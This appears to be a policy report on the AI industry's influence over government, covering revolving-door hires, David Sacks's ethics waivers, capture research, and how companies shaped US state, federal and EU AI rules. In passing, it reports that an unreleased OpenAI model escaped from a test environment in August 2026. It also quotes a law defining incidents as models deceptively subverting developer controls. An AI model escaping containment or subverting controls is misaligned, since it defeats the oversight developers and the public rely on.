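| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA until February 2024 | OpenAI's board, June 2024 |
| Sasha Baker | Senior Defense Department policy official under Biden | Head of national security policy at OpenAI, 2024 |
| Aaron Chatterji | White House coordinator for the law that subsidises chip factories | OpenAI's chief economist, October 2024 |
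| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of CAISI's predecessor until February 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology director at the National Security Council until January 2025 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic, 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, February 2026 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term | President of Meta, January 2026 |
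| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, October 2025 |
| George Osborne | British chancellor, 2010 to 2016 | Head of OpenAI's work with foreign governments, from early 2026 |
| Cédric O | French digital minister until 2022 | Adviser to and shareholder in the French lab Mistral, 2023 |

Kelly's move is the closest to the kind economists worry about, because she ran the American testing body and then joined Anthropic, whose models it had tested. But she left after a change of president, when few Biden appointees could expect to stay. Showing that the prospect of a job affected her work would require evidence from her time in office, such as gentler treatment of Anthropic than of its rivals, and no such evidence is public.

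The June 2026 order on pre-release review gave Nakasone's former agency power over OpenAI. Generals of his rank may not lobby the Defense Department for two years after they retire, and Nakasone's two years ended a few months before Trump signed the order.

Anthropic hired several officials who had worked for Biden, and Sacks has used this to portray the company as a political opponent. If Anthropic wanted influence over the Trump administration, these hires were poor choices, and Liddell, who had worked in Trump's White House, was a better one. He joined the board when Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was becoming serious, and within months the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company anyway.

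Sunak set up what became Britain's AI Security Institute and now advises a lab whose models the institute tests. He says he gives his pay to charity. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had put money into Anthropic and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build the kind of models it tests. Yet the institute has published more test results than CAISI, which suggests that former lab staff can run an active overseer if the government lets them.

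As a French minister, Cédric O supported European rules for the technology industry. In 2023, as an adviser to Mistral, he campaigned against strict duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act. The French government took a similar position, but it also wanted a national champion in AI, so his campaign may not have been the reason. Aura Salla left the European Commission in 2020 to lead Meta's lobbying in Brussels. In 2024, Finnish voters elected her to the European Parliament, which helps write the laws she used to lobby on.

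### What the law forbids

The main American rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids executive branch officials to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, an outside employer, or any company with which they are negotiating for a job. A CAISI tester must therefore stop testing OpenAI's models once job talks with OpenAI have begun, but may continue while only hoping for an offer.

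Section 208 covers "particular matters", including a contract with one company or a rule aimed at one industry, but not a broad policy such as a change to income tax. The person who appoints an official can waive Section 208 in advance after deciding that the official's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work.

The law restricts officials less in matters involving past employers. For one year after leaving an employer, they should normally stay out of cases in which it is a party, but their agency can let them take part. Biden required his appointees to wait two years, but Trump cancelled that requirement on the day he returned to office.

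Special government employees are temporary officials who work under looser rules. Congress created the category in 1962 so that the government could use outside experts, and limited them to 130 days of work in any 365. Unlike ordinary officials, they may draw a private salary while they serve. Section 208 still applies to them, which is why Sacks needed waivers. Musk had the same status and left as his 130 days were running out.

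Other rules apply after an official leaves, during what people call a cooling-off period:

- Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case they worked on.
- Most senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year.
- Cabinet members and former senators must wait two years before they lobby.

These rules restrict former officials' contacts with the government, but most officials can still take a job in the industry. Some who handled contracts worth over $10 million must wait a year before the contractor can pay them. A White House adviser can join a lab the day after leaving and tell its lobbyists whom to call and which arguments will work.

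British ministers must wait two years after leaving office before lobbying the government. Sunak accepted this condition, which expired in July 2026. The committee that set his terms could only advise. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work to other bodies. European commissioners also may not lobby for two years after leaving office, the Commission's president for three, and senior Commission staff for one.

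### The Sacks waivers

Before Sacks joined the White House, he and Craft Ventures held Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks also owned shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase and the online broker Robinhood, and had money in crypto venture funds. He and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto-related assets, of which at least $85 million was his.

They kept stakes in private crypto companies, which are harder to sell. His share of BitGo, which stores crypto for clients, made up about 2.5% of his assets, and his share of Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin software, about 1.1%. On 5 March 2025 the White House gave him a waiver for matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The waiver let him help write rules for the whole industry, but its wording doesn't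 cover decisions about one company, such as a contract with BitGo. That limit gave little protection, because a rule that makes crypto companies more valuable generally makes BitGo more valuable too.

In June 2025 the White House published a second waiver, which dealt with AI. Sacks sold his holdings in large AI developers and data-centre companies, including xAI, Meta and Amazon, but he kept much more in AI than he had in crypto. According to Gizmodo, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks and his firm, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings had described 438 of those companies as makers of software or hardware. The count is a poor measure of his stake in AI policy, because almost every software company now uses AI and many of the holdings may be tiny.

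The White House justified the crypto waiver on the grounds that Sacks's remaining investments were a small share of his wealth. Senator Elizabeth Warren put the figure at under 3.8% in a May 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). This test favours the rich, because a small share of a large fortune can still be a large sum. An official with $500 million who holds 3.8% of it in crypto has $19 million at stake, while an official with $200,000 and the same share has $7,600. Warren also noted that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders couldn't check the percentage.

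Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the documents were "sham ethics waivers", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called on Sacks to resign. Sam Altman and other Silicon Valley executives responded publicly to the Times investigation, according to Fortune (2025), and dozens of Sacks's friends in the industry defended him.

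Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Some evidence supports this. He sold his stake in Groq, a chip company that later made a licensing deal with Nvidia, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*. Ordinary officials who must sell investments can postpone the tax on their gains, but by law special government employees cannot. He says he sold his xAI stake in February or March, so he apparently held it for his first weeks in office.

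He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers, but the March waiver is less clear on this. According to Warren, it recorded that the White House had consulted the office but left the decision to the White House. Trump had fired the office's director a month before.

The 130-day limit led to another dispute. Sacks planned to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. At two and a half days a week, his time in Washington alone would use all 130 days in a year. The ethics office counts any day toward the limit if a special government employee does more than trivial official work on it, wherever they do it. Even an hour of calls to the White House from California could count as a full day.

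In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked. They pointed out that 167 business days had passed since the inauguration (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). To stay within the 130-day limit, he would have had to take at least 37 of them off. Craft said that he was dividing his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said that it counted only the days he worked as adviser. Neither gave a public total, so outsiders cannot tell whether he exceeded the limit.

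It is harder to establish whether Sacks's investments changed his advice than whether he was allowed to keep them. He pressed for the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted. The order probably helped many companies in Craft's portfolio. But someone who thinks regulation will ruin a promising industry is likely both to invest in it and to oppose regulating it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that he worried less about the conflicts of interest than about Sacks's judgement.

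In autumn 2026, Sacks opposed AI companies' call for the government to coordinate a slowdown, warning of "regulatory capture". The lobbying group Innovation Council Action repeated his arguments. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft. Craft says that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim found no sign that it had done so.

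### How a job can change a decision

A move between a lab and the government can affect policy in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

An official may do favours for a possible future employer. The strength of the temptation depends on what the employer rewards. If a job at a lab would earn an official an extra $3 million, and the chance of getting it is 15% after being lenient and 10% after being strict, leniency is worth 5% of $3 million, or $150,000, to the official. If the lab would rather hire people who are good at finding faults, the two chances might be reversed, and strictness would be worth $150,000.

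AI companies pay well for people who can break their models, which gives testers a reason to be thorough. But other labs and future employers can only value work they can see. Since CAISI stopped publishing its research, a tester who finds a serious flaw has had fewer ways to build a reputation, and the lab that owns the model may be the only employer that learns of the flaw. Keeping results secret may therefore have made leniency more attractive to testers.

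An official may be loyal to a past employer because they own unsold shares, owe their career to a former boss or want to go back. Selling the shares removes only the first of these reasons. Loyalty should help that employer in particular, so it would show up as better treatment for Scale AI or Meta than for their rivals.

An official who has spent years in the industry may share its general outlook, as in Kwak's account of cultural capture. This would help even labs the official has never worked for, so a ban on dealing with a former employer would not prevent it.

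Finally, people from labs know things the government needs to know. Paul Christiano helped develop the main technique for training chatbots from human feedback while he was at OpenAI. In 2024 he joined the first leadership team of CAISI's predecessor as head of AI safety (BABL AI, *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A rule against hiring from labs would have excluded him and, in Britain, Irving and Leung. A former official who joins a lab may also help it obey rules that its engineers don't understand.

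### What happened in other industries

Counting job moves can't separate these explanations. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists the revolving door among 27 patterns of corporate influence. The researchers found 249 examples of these patterns in 100 articles published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation and disputed readings of existing law. The count includes only what writers noticed at those events, so it may have missed hires that drew little attention.

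*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measures the value of connections by examining what happened to lobbyists when the United States senator they had once worked for left office. These lobbyists lost a useful contact but kept their knowledge of law and procedure. The revenue they generated fell by 24%, at once and for years afterwards. It fell further when the senator had been more senior or sat on powerful committees.

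So clients had been paying partly for access to one person. The remaining 76% of what they paid wasn't all for expertise, since lobbyists know other people too. The result also suggests that Biden's former officials became much less valuable as contacts in January 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI probably hired officials who left at that time for what they knew, or for their contacts among career staff and future Democratic officials.

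*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found signs that patent examiners favoured future employers. Many examiners later join law firms that file patent applications, and examiners approved roughly 13% to 18% more patents for the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms they might have wanted to join, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests the extra approvals went to weaker inventions.

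That pattern is hard to explain by a shared outlook, which wouldn't change with the number of vacancies at a firm. Examiners may still have known a favoured firm's lawyers and trusted their work, though the lower quality of the patents suggests that this trust was misplaced.

By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, enforced the law harder if they later left for private firms, according to the main tests in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). The paper, by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how much money the agency recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Smaller groups of cases showed some signs of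 leniency.

The two studies don't contradict each other if different employers reward different things. A law firm that defends companies in court wants someone who has won difficult cases, and it can look up the results. A firm that files patents may care more about good relations with the patent office. CAISI's work is now closer to the patent examiner's in that a tester uses private judgement on one company's product and the public rarely sees the result. One difference is that several people usually test a frontier model, so a lenient tester would have to persuade colleagues.

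In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied announcements of Senate-confirmed appointments to the Defense Department under six presidents. When a president nominated someone with ties to a company, that company's share price rose more than overall market movements would have predicted. The rise was larger for top jobs and for nominations that investors hadn't expected. Shares of close competitors didn't move.

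The last result best distinguishes the explanations. If investors had expected the nominee to be friendly to the whole defence industry, competitors' shares should have risen too. They expected a benefit for one company, because the official would either favour it or understand its products. But share prices measure only what investors believed, and investors may have overestimated what a former executive would do. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI appointments, and it would have been difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares.

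### Executives for a dollar a year

The United States has used company executives to run a national project before. During the Second World War, hundreds of them managed military production from Washington. The government paid many of them one dollar a year, and their companies kept paying their salaries. A Senate committee led by Senator Harry Truman investigated the arrangement.

In January 1942 the committee reported that these men were, in effect, lobbyists for their companies. It argued that they naturally saw problems as their industry did and turned to the large firms they knew, so small manufacturers lost work they could have done. It didn't accuse most of them of dishonesty. The committee wanted the government to hire people who had given up their company pay.

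Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who had just taken charge of war production, refused. He told the senators that he couldn't get enough experts on government salaries, partly because executives had mortgages and other commitments that depended on their usual income. Truman disliked the answer but let Nelson keep the system. Nelson barred the executives from decisions that directly affected their own companies.

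Robert Guthrie, an official in Nelson's agency, resigned in March 1942 and complained that colleagues from industry were slowing the conversion of civilian factories to war work. The committee investigated and largely agreed with him. Companies that made radios and refrigerators were reluctant to give up a profitable market, and Nelson's ban didn't stop a sympathetic official from giving a whole industry more time to convert.

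American factories nevertheless built about 300,000 military aircraft during the war, so the dollar-a-year system did not prevent enormous output. The system also had a check that frontier AI lacks, because anyone could count finished aircraft and officials could see within months whether a factory had converted to war production.

### Fellows paid by donors

Organisations that worry about AI's dangers also pay for people to work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows in technology policy and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

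Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported on the fellows in October 2023. Critics told him the fellows directed attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some also thought the licensing rules that people in this network favoured would protect leading labs from competition. The funder had ties to one of those labs, Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in it, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to its president and later took a job there.

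Horizon replied that it doesn't lobby, that its funders have no say over where fellows go, and that the fellows work for the office that takes them. Those safeguards address direct instructions to fellows but do less about how fellows are selected. A programme that recruits people who already worry about AI will send people with that outlook to Congress, even if nobody tells them what to do there.

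VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at CAISI's parent institute had similar objections to Christiano's appointment because of his links to effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding. He was also one of the most accomplished researchers the government could have hired, so appointing him involved the same trade-off as hiring people from labs.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had also helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither report showed that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. A senator with no AI specialist on staff has good reason to accept a fellow from either source. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that the office will then do more work on AI, starting with the problems the fellow knows best.

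## Policy texts written by the companies

A company can also influence policy by writing some of it. Officials who want to regulate frontier models need definitions, thresholds and deadlines, and the companies supply them for free. The text may be a public blueprint, a reply to a government request for comments, a letter about a bill, or edits that a lobbyist emails to a legislator's aide. Officials may use its ideas or wording in a draft, which others then edit before it becomes law.

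### How a company's wording gets into law

One of the best-documented cases comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told banks to move some of their trading in swaps, a type of financial contract, out of the units that hold insured deposits. In 2013 a House committee approved a bill to undo most of that rule. The New York Times obtained emails showing that Citigroup's lobbyists had helped draft it. More than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations, and two important paragraphs matched the banks' draft almost word for word.

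The House passed the bill but the Senate ignored it, so a good draft wasn't enough for the banks. They also needed a good opportunity, which came in December 2014 when Congress put the provision into a large spending bill that it had to pass to keep the government open. Even in this case, the emails don't show what the committee would have done without Citigroup. The banks weren't the only ones who disliked the original rule, which the chairman of the Federal Reserve had criticised in 2010.

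State legislators commonly copy model bills written by companies and interest groups. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million state bills with such models and found more than 10,000 copied over eight years, of which more than 2,100 became law. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislators with less staff and less time were more likely to use model bills from ALEC, a group that brings together companies and conservative legislators. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as free help for busy politicians.

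### Tracing a text

Researchers usually start by looking for shared wording. A program can split two documents into overlapping five-word sequences and count how many appear in both. The method misses reworded ideas, and changing just the fifth word of a ten-word sentence alters five of its six sequences. Researchers also have to discount standard legal phrases, which appear in thousands of unrelated bills.

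Dated drafts help show who wrote something first. Leaked edits are better evidence because they can show who changed a particular line. But a company may ask for something officials already planned, or both may have copied from someone else.

A match between a company's text and a law can be misleading about who copied whom. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework defines one type of safety incident as a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, in almost the same words as SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. The law came first, and Anthropic (2026) recommends following the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A program that ignored dates might still identify the framework as the source. But Anthropic had given the bill's author technical help in 2025, so the dates don't rule out that the company suggested the law's wording.

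*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes such similarities to "coevolution". The same few companies, academics and campaigners have advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill and then helped lead the drafting of a European code. Governments have also supplied ideas, such as the computing-power threshold in most state bills, which first appeared in President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

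Company texts and official policy can develop together while companies also influence officials, since the labs took part in the discussions. The best evidence of influence would be officials adopting an unusual proposal soon after a company asked for it, when they had previously resisted it and nobody else had requested it.

### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google both replied on 13 March, among more than 10,000 commenters, and the administration published the plan in July. Many of their requests match it, but the administration had already been moving in the same direction on several of them:

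| Subject | Company request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Administration's position before the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Both companies wanted federal policy to override state rules on frontier models | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds; communications regulator to review state rules | Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI, but the order didn't mention state laws |
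| Power and data centres | Both wanted faster permits and more electricity | Faster permits and use of federal land | Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day |
| Chip exports | Both wanted changes to a Biden rule that limited sales by country | Promotion of American AI exports to allies; tighter enforcement against rivals | Trump had ordered a review of export controls |
| Testing | OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department | CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks | Trump had revoked Biden's safety order, and the future of CAISI's predecessor was uncertain |
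| Copyright | Both wanted training on copyrighted work to stay legal | Nothing | No stated policy |

The companies' influence is hardest to see on energy, where Trump had acted almost two months before they wrote. It is more plausible on state laws, because they asked for something the administration hadn't yet proposed in public. They got only part of it, since the plan put financial pressure on states but left their laws in force, and only Congress or the courts could do more. They got nothing on copyright, although Trump said on the day he released the plan that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they used.

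*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and politicians both use the race with China to justify giving up safety rules. It quotes OpenAI warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google describing a "global AI competition". But Vice President Vance had already told a summit in Paris in February that too much regulation could kill the industry. By March the companies were telling the White House something it already believed, which may have made their specific requests easier to accept.

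### California

California's laws are better documented. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take care to prevent catastrophes. In July Anthropic (2024) sent legislators a seven-page letter offering to support the bill if they made a long list of changes. Wiener amended the bill in August, and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of a group that supported the bill, lists the amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

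| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No new agency for frontier models | No new agency; main duties moved to an existing one | No new agency |
| Before any harm, penalties only for having no safety plan, not following it, lying about it or creating imminent danger | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk | Fines for breaking rules on safety plans, reports and honesty |
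| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower rules for employees only | Contractors included, with lighter duties | Contractors excluded |
| After a catastrophe, courts to consider the quality of the company's safety plan | Included | Not included |

SB 53 meets the first four requests but not the last, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had argued that the state should let companies write their own safety plans and then hold them responsible if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. It supported SB 53 even though the bill gives companies most of that freedom without the added liability.

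Wiener could also have taken the matching reporting time from the EU's AI Act. The Act, published eleven days before Anthropic's letter, gives makers of high-risk systems 15 days to report most serious incidents.

Anthropic didn't get all the changes it wanted to California's SB 1047 in 2024. In a follow-up letter that August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill could meaningfully reduce serious risks but still objected to some of the powers it gave the state to act before any harm had occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

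SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators had followed their report by adding yearly outside audits, starting in 2030. Most of the weakening came in two rounds of amendments, on 29 August and 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and said that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". They included:

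- removing the audits
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million
- taking away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- keeping companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view.

Another edit changed when a company must report stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The July draft covered thefts that could lead to safety risks, while the final law covers only those that result in death or injury. A thief who has the weights can train away a model's safeguards, so a report made only after somebody is hurt may come too late to help. One change instead made the law stricter, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

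Nobody has publicly established which company asked for which edit. Two trade groups opposed the bill, and three more, including TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press, for its article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer when asked who had made individual edits. The legislature also refused to release its correspondence with the industry, citing an exemption in its own open-records law.

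There is good evidence that the industry as a whole weakened SB 53, because an official document cites the industry's objections as the reason. The evidence against any one lab is much weaker. Newsom's veto of the stronger bill also gave Wiener a reason to accept a weaker one, regardless of who was lobbying him.

OpenAI's requests are easier to follow because it published them. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models or had a testing agreement with CAISI. The final law adopts a much narrower version of this idea, letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, but not a signature on the EU code. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding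 monitoring of models during training.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent its sponsors a marked-up version that replaced the entire text with California's law. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* described the changes, citing two people who had seen the document. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed that the changes removed provisions the industry opposed.

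New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, Hochul and the sponsors agreed on a version that took much of its text from California but kept some of the original provisions:

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
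| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as the redline |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, less if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Evidence of increased risk is enough | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
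| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The San Francisco Public Press compared the New York and California texts and found that the industry-friendly provisions New York took from California matched the original by about 95%. That figure covers only the borrowed passages, so it was bound to be high and shows little about how much of the whole law is the same.

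Nobody disputes that New York copied California, but it is harder to establish why Hochul wanted to. One of the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Leading the Future launched its first attack ad against the other sponsor, Alex Bores, in the same week as the redline.

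But supporters of the bill also held a fundraiser for Hochul, which raised about $250,000. Her spokeswoman said donations do not affect her decisions. A governor might also copy another state's law to spare companies two sets of rules, the reason Tech:NYC (2025) gave for welcoming the result.

Accounts differ on whether the redline was what the industry had asked for. According to Dayen, a Tech:NYC representative had said the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul went further than Tech:NYC wanted, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. If Lapowsky's sources are right, at least part of the change came from Hochul's own office.

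CSIS reports that California and New York both dropped audit requirements after industry opposition, but Illinois made audits compulsory in SB 315. SB 315 is closer to the safety-plan bill that Anthropic had backed in Illinois than to OpenAI's liability bill, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Anthropic shaped it. By June, OpenAI was also calling for yearly audits in federal law.

All these laws build on an idea the industry tried first, that a developer writes, publishes and follows its own plan for handling dangerous models. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023, other labs followed, and legislators then made the practice compulsory. A word-by-word comparison of bills would miss this influence, which may matter more than the size of a fine because the company mostly decides what its plan contains. Legislators had a sensible reason to accept this, since nobody yet knew which safety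 measures worked best.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models a few broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025 with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had far less access.

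The third public draft, in March 2025, moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that companies must always assess to an optional one. The industry also fought a duty to have outsiders evaluate models, arguing that it went beyond the Act. The final code keeps that duty but, according to CSIS, lets a company skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if the company can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often while there are so few evaluators.

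OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the final text still required something of the companies.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. The part on AI took effect in July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 12 to 16 months. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French lab Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

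Here too, the industry got part of what it wanted. The Commission had another reason to agree, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The companies had also asked the EU to pause the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier labs. The EU refused, and its powers to enforce those rules began in August 2026 as planned. The omnibus also added regulation by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

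### Two proposals for a federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans for federal law eight days apart. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would go further.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
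| Who is covered? | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no threshold given | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
| Who tests the models? | CAISI, before public release, with regular checks by private assessors that CAISI has certified | The developer and at least one independent evaluator, with government perhaps taking over later |
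| What if a model is dangerous? | CAISI recommends fixes, but the developer decides whether to release it and must publish its response | Options include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
| What if the tests aren't finished? | If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty | A missing or rushed evaluation can itself lead to penalties |
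| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | Federal law overrides them only if it is at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures, and then only narrowly |
| Does compliance protect a company from lawsuits? | No "blanket safe harbors" | No |

OpenAI's plan would automatically let labs release a model if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it, so testing would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI can finish 20 evaluations a year on time and the labs submit 30 models. Ten models could go on sale before CAISI had finished testing them. OpenAI does want Congress to give CAISI more money and staff before testing becomes compulsory. Khan (2026), who marked up the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests giving CAISI a short extension instead of automatically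 permitting release.

Khan also points out that OpenAI's plan doesn't define "severe risk," although its rules on testing and whistleblowers rely on the term. The plan also doesn't say how powerful a model must be before CAISI tests it, or what standard of care a court should apply after an accident. CAISI would develop its tests with the labs, using measurements the labs supply. Khan thinks this would give the companies their most lasting influence, because whoever designs the tests largely determines what counts as dangerous.

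OpenAI's plan would override state laws once a comprehensive federal system was in place. Khan worries that Congress might do the easy part first and cancel the state laws years before the federal tests exist, leaving companies subject to neither. OpenAI's text doesn't ask for this.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous models. The company's framework presents that power as a range of options and would let lawmakers begin with something lighter. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only on dangers reported by the developer or the outside evaluator, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. A developer that chose its own evaluator could then influence both sources of those reports. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests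 that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random.

OpenAI's plan would give the labs predictable release dates and fewer conflicting rules, while states would lose some of their power. Taxpayers would pay for a larger CAISI, which would cost about $100 million a year if Congress followed a House draft that Khan cites. Developers would pay for their own audits. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using untested frontier models, but Khan warns that this could steer government contracts to a few established companies. The public would get published test results, which it mostly lacks now.

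Anthropic's plan would burden developers more, because a failed evaluation could delay a product. Anthropic, which restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking abilities, might be one of the first affected. But a lab that already holds back dangerous models loses less from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

Both plans also concentrate on catastrophes and say little about fraud, discrimination or lost jobs. Khan calls OpenAI's narrow definition of safety the most consequential choice in its plan. The definition is defensible because it covers the risks that could kill the most people, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI to the public. If Congress only chose between the two plans, it would debate whether the government should be able to block a model and might never discuss the other harms.

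### Do safety rules protect the large labs?

Some critics think labs support safety rules to hurt smaller competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. In the same way, sincere safety campaigners might help large labs get rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

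The concern has some basis. If complying with a law cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but less than 0.1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In 2023 OpenAI also called for the government to license powerful models, which is the kind of rule most likely to keep newcomers out.

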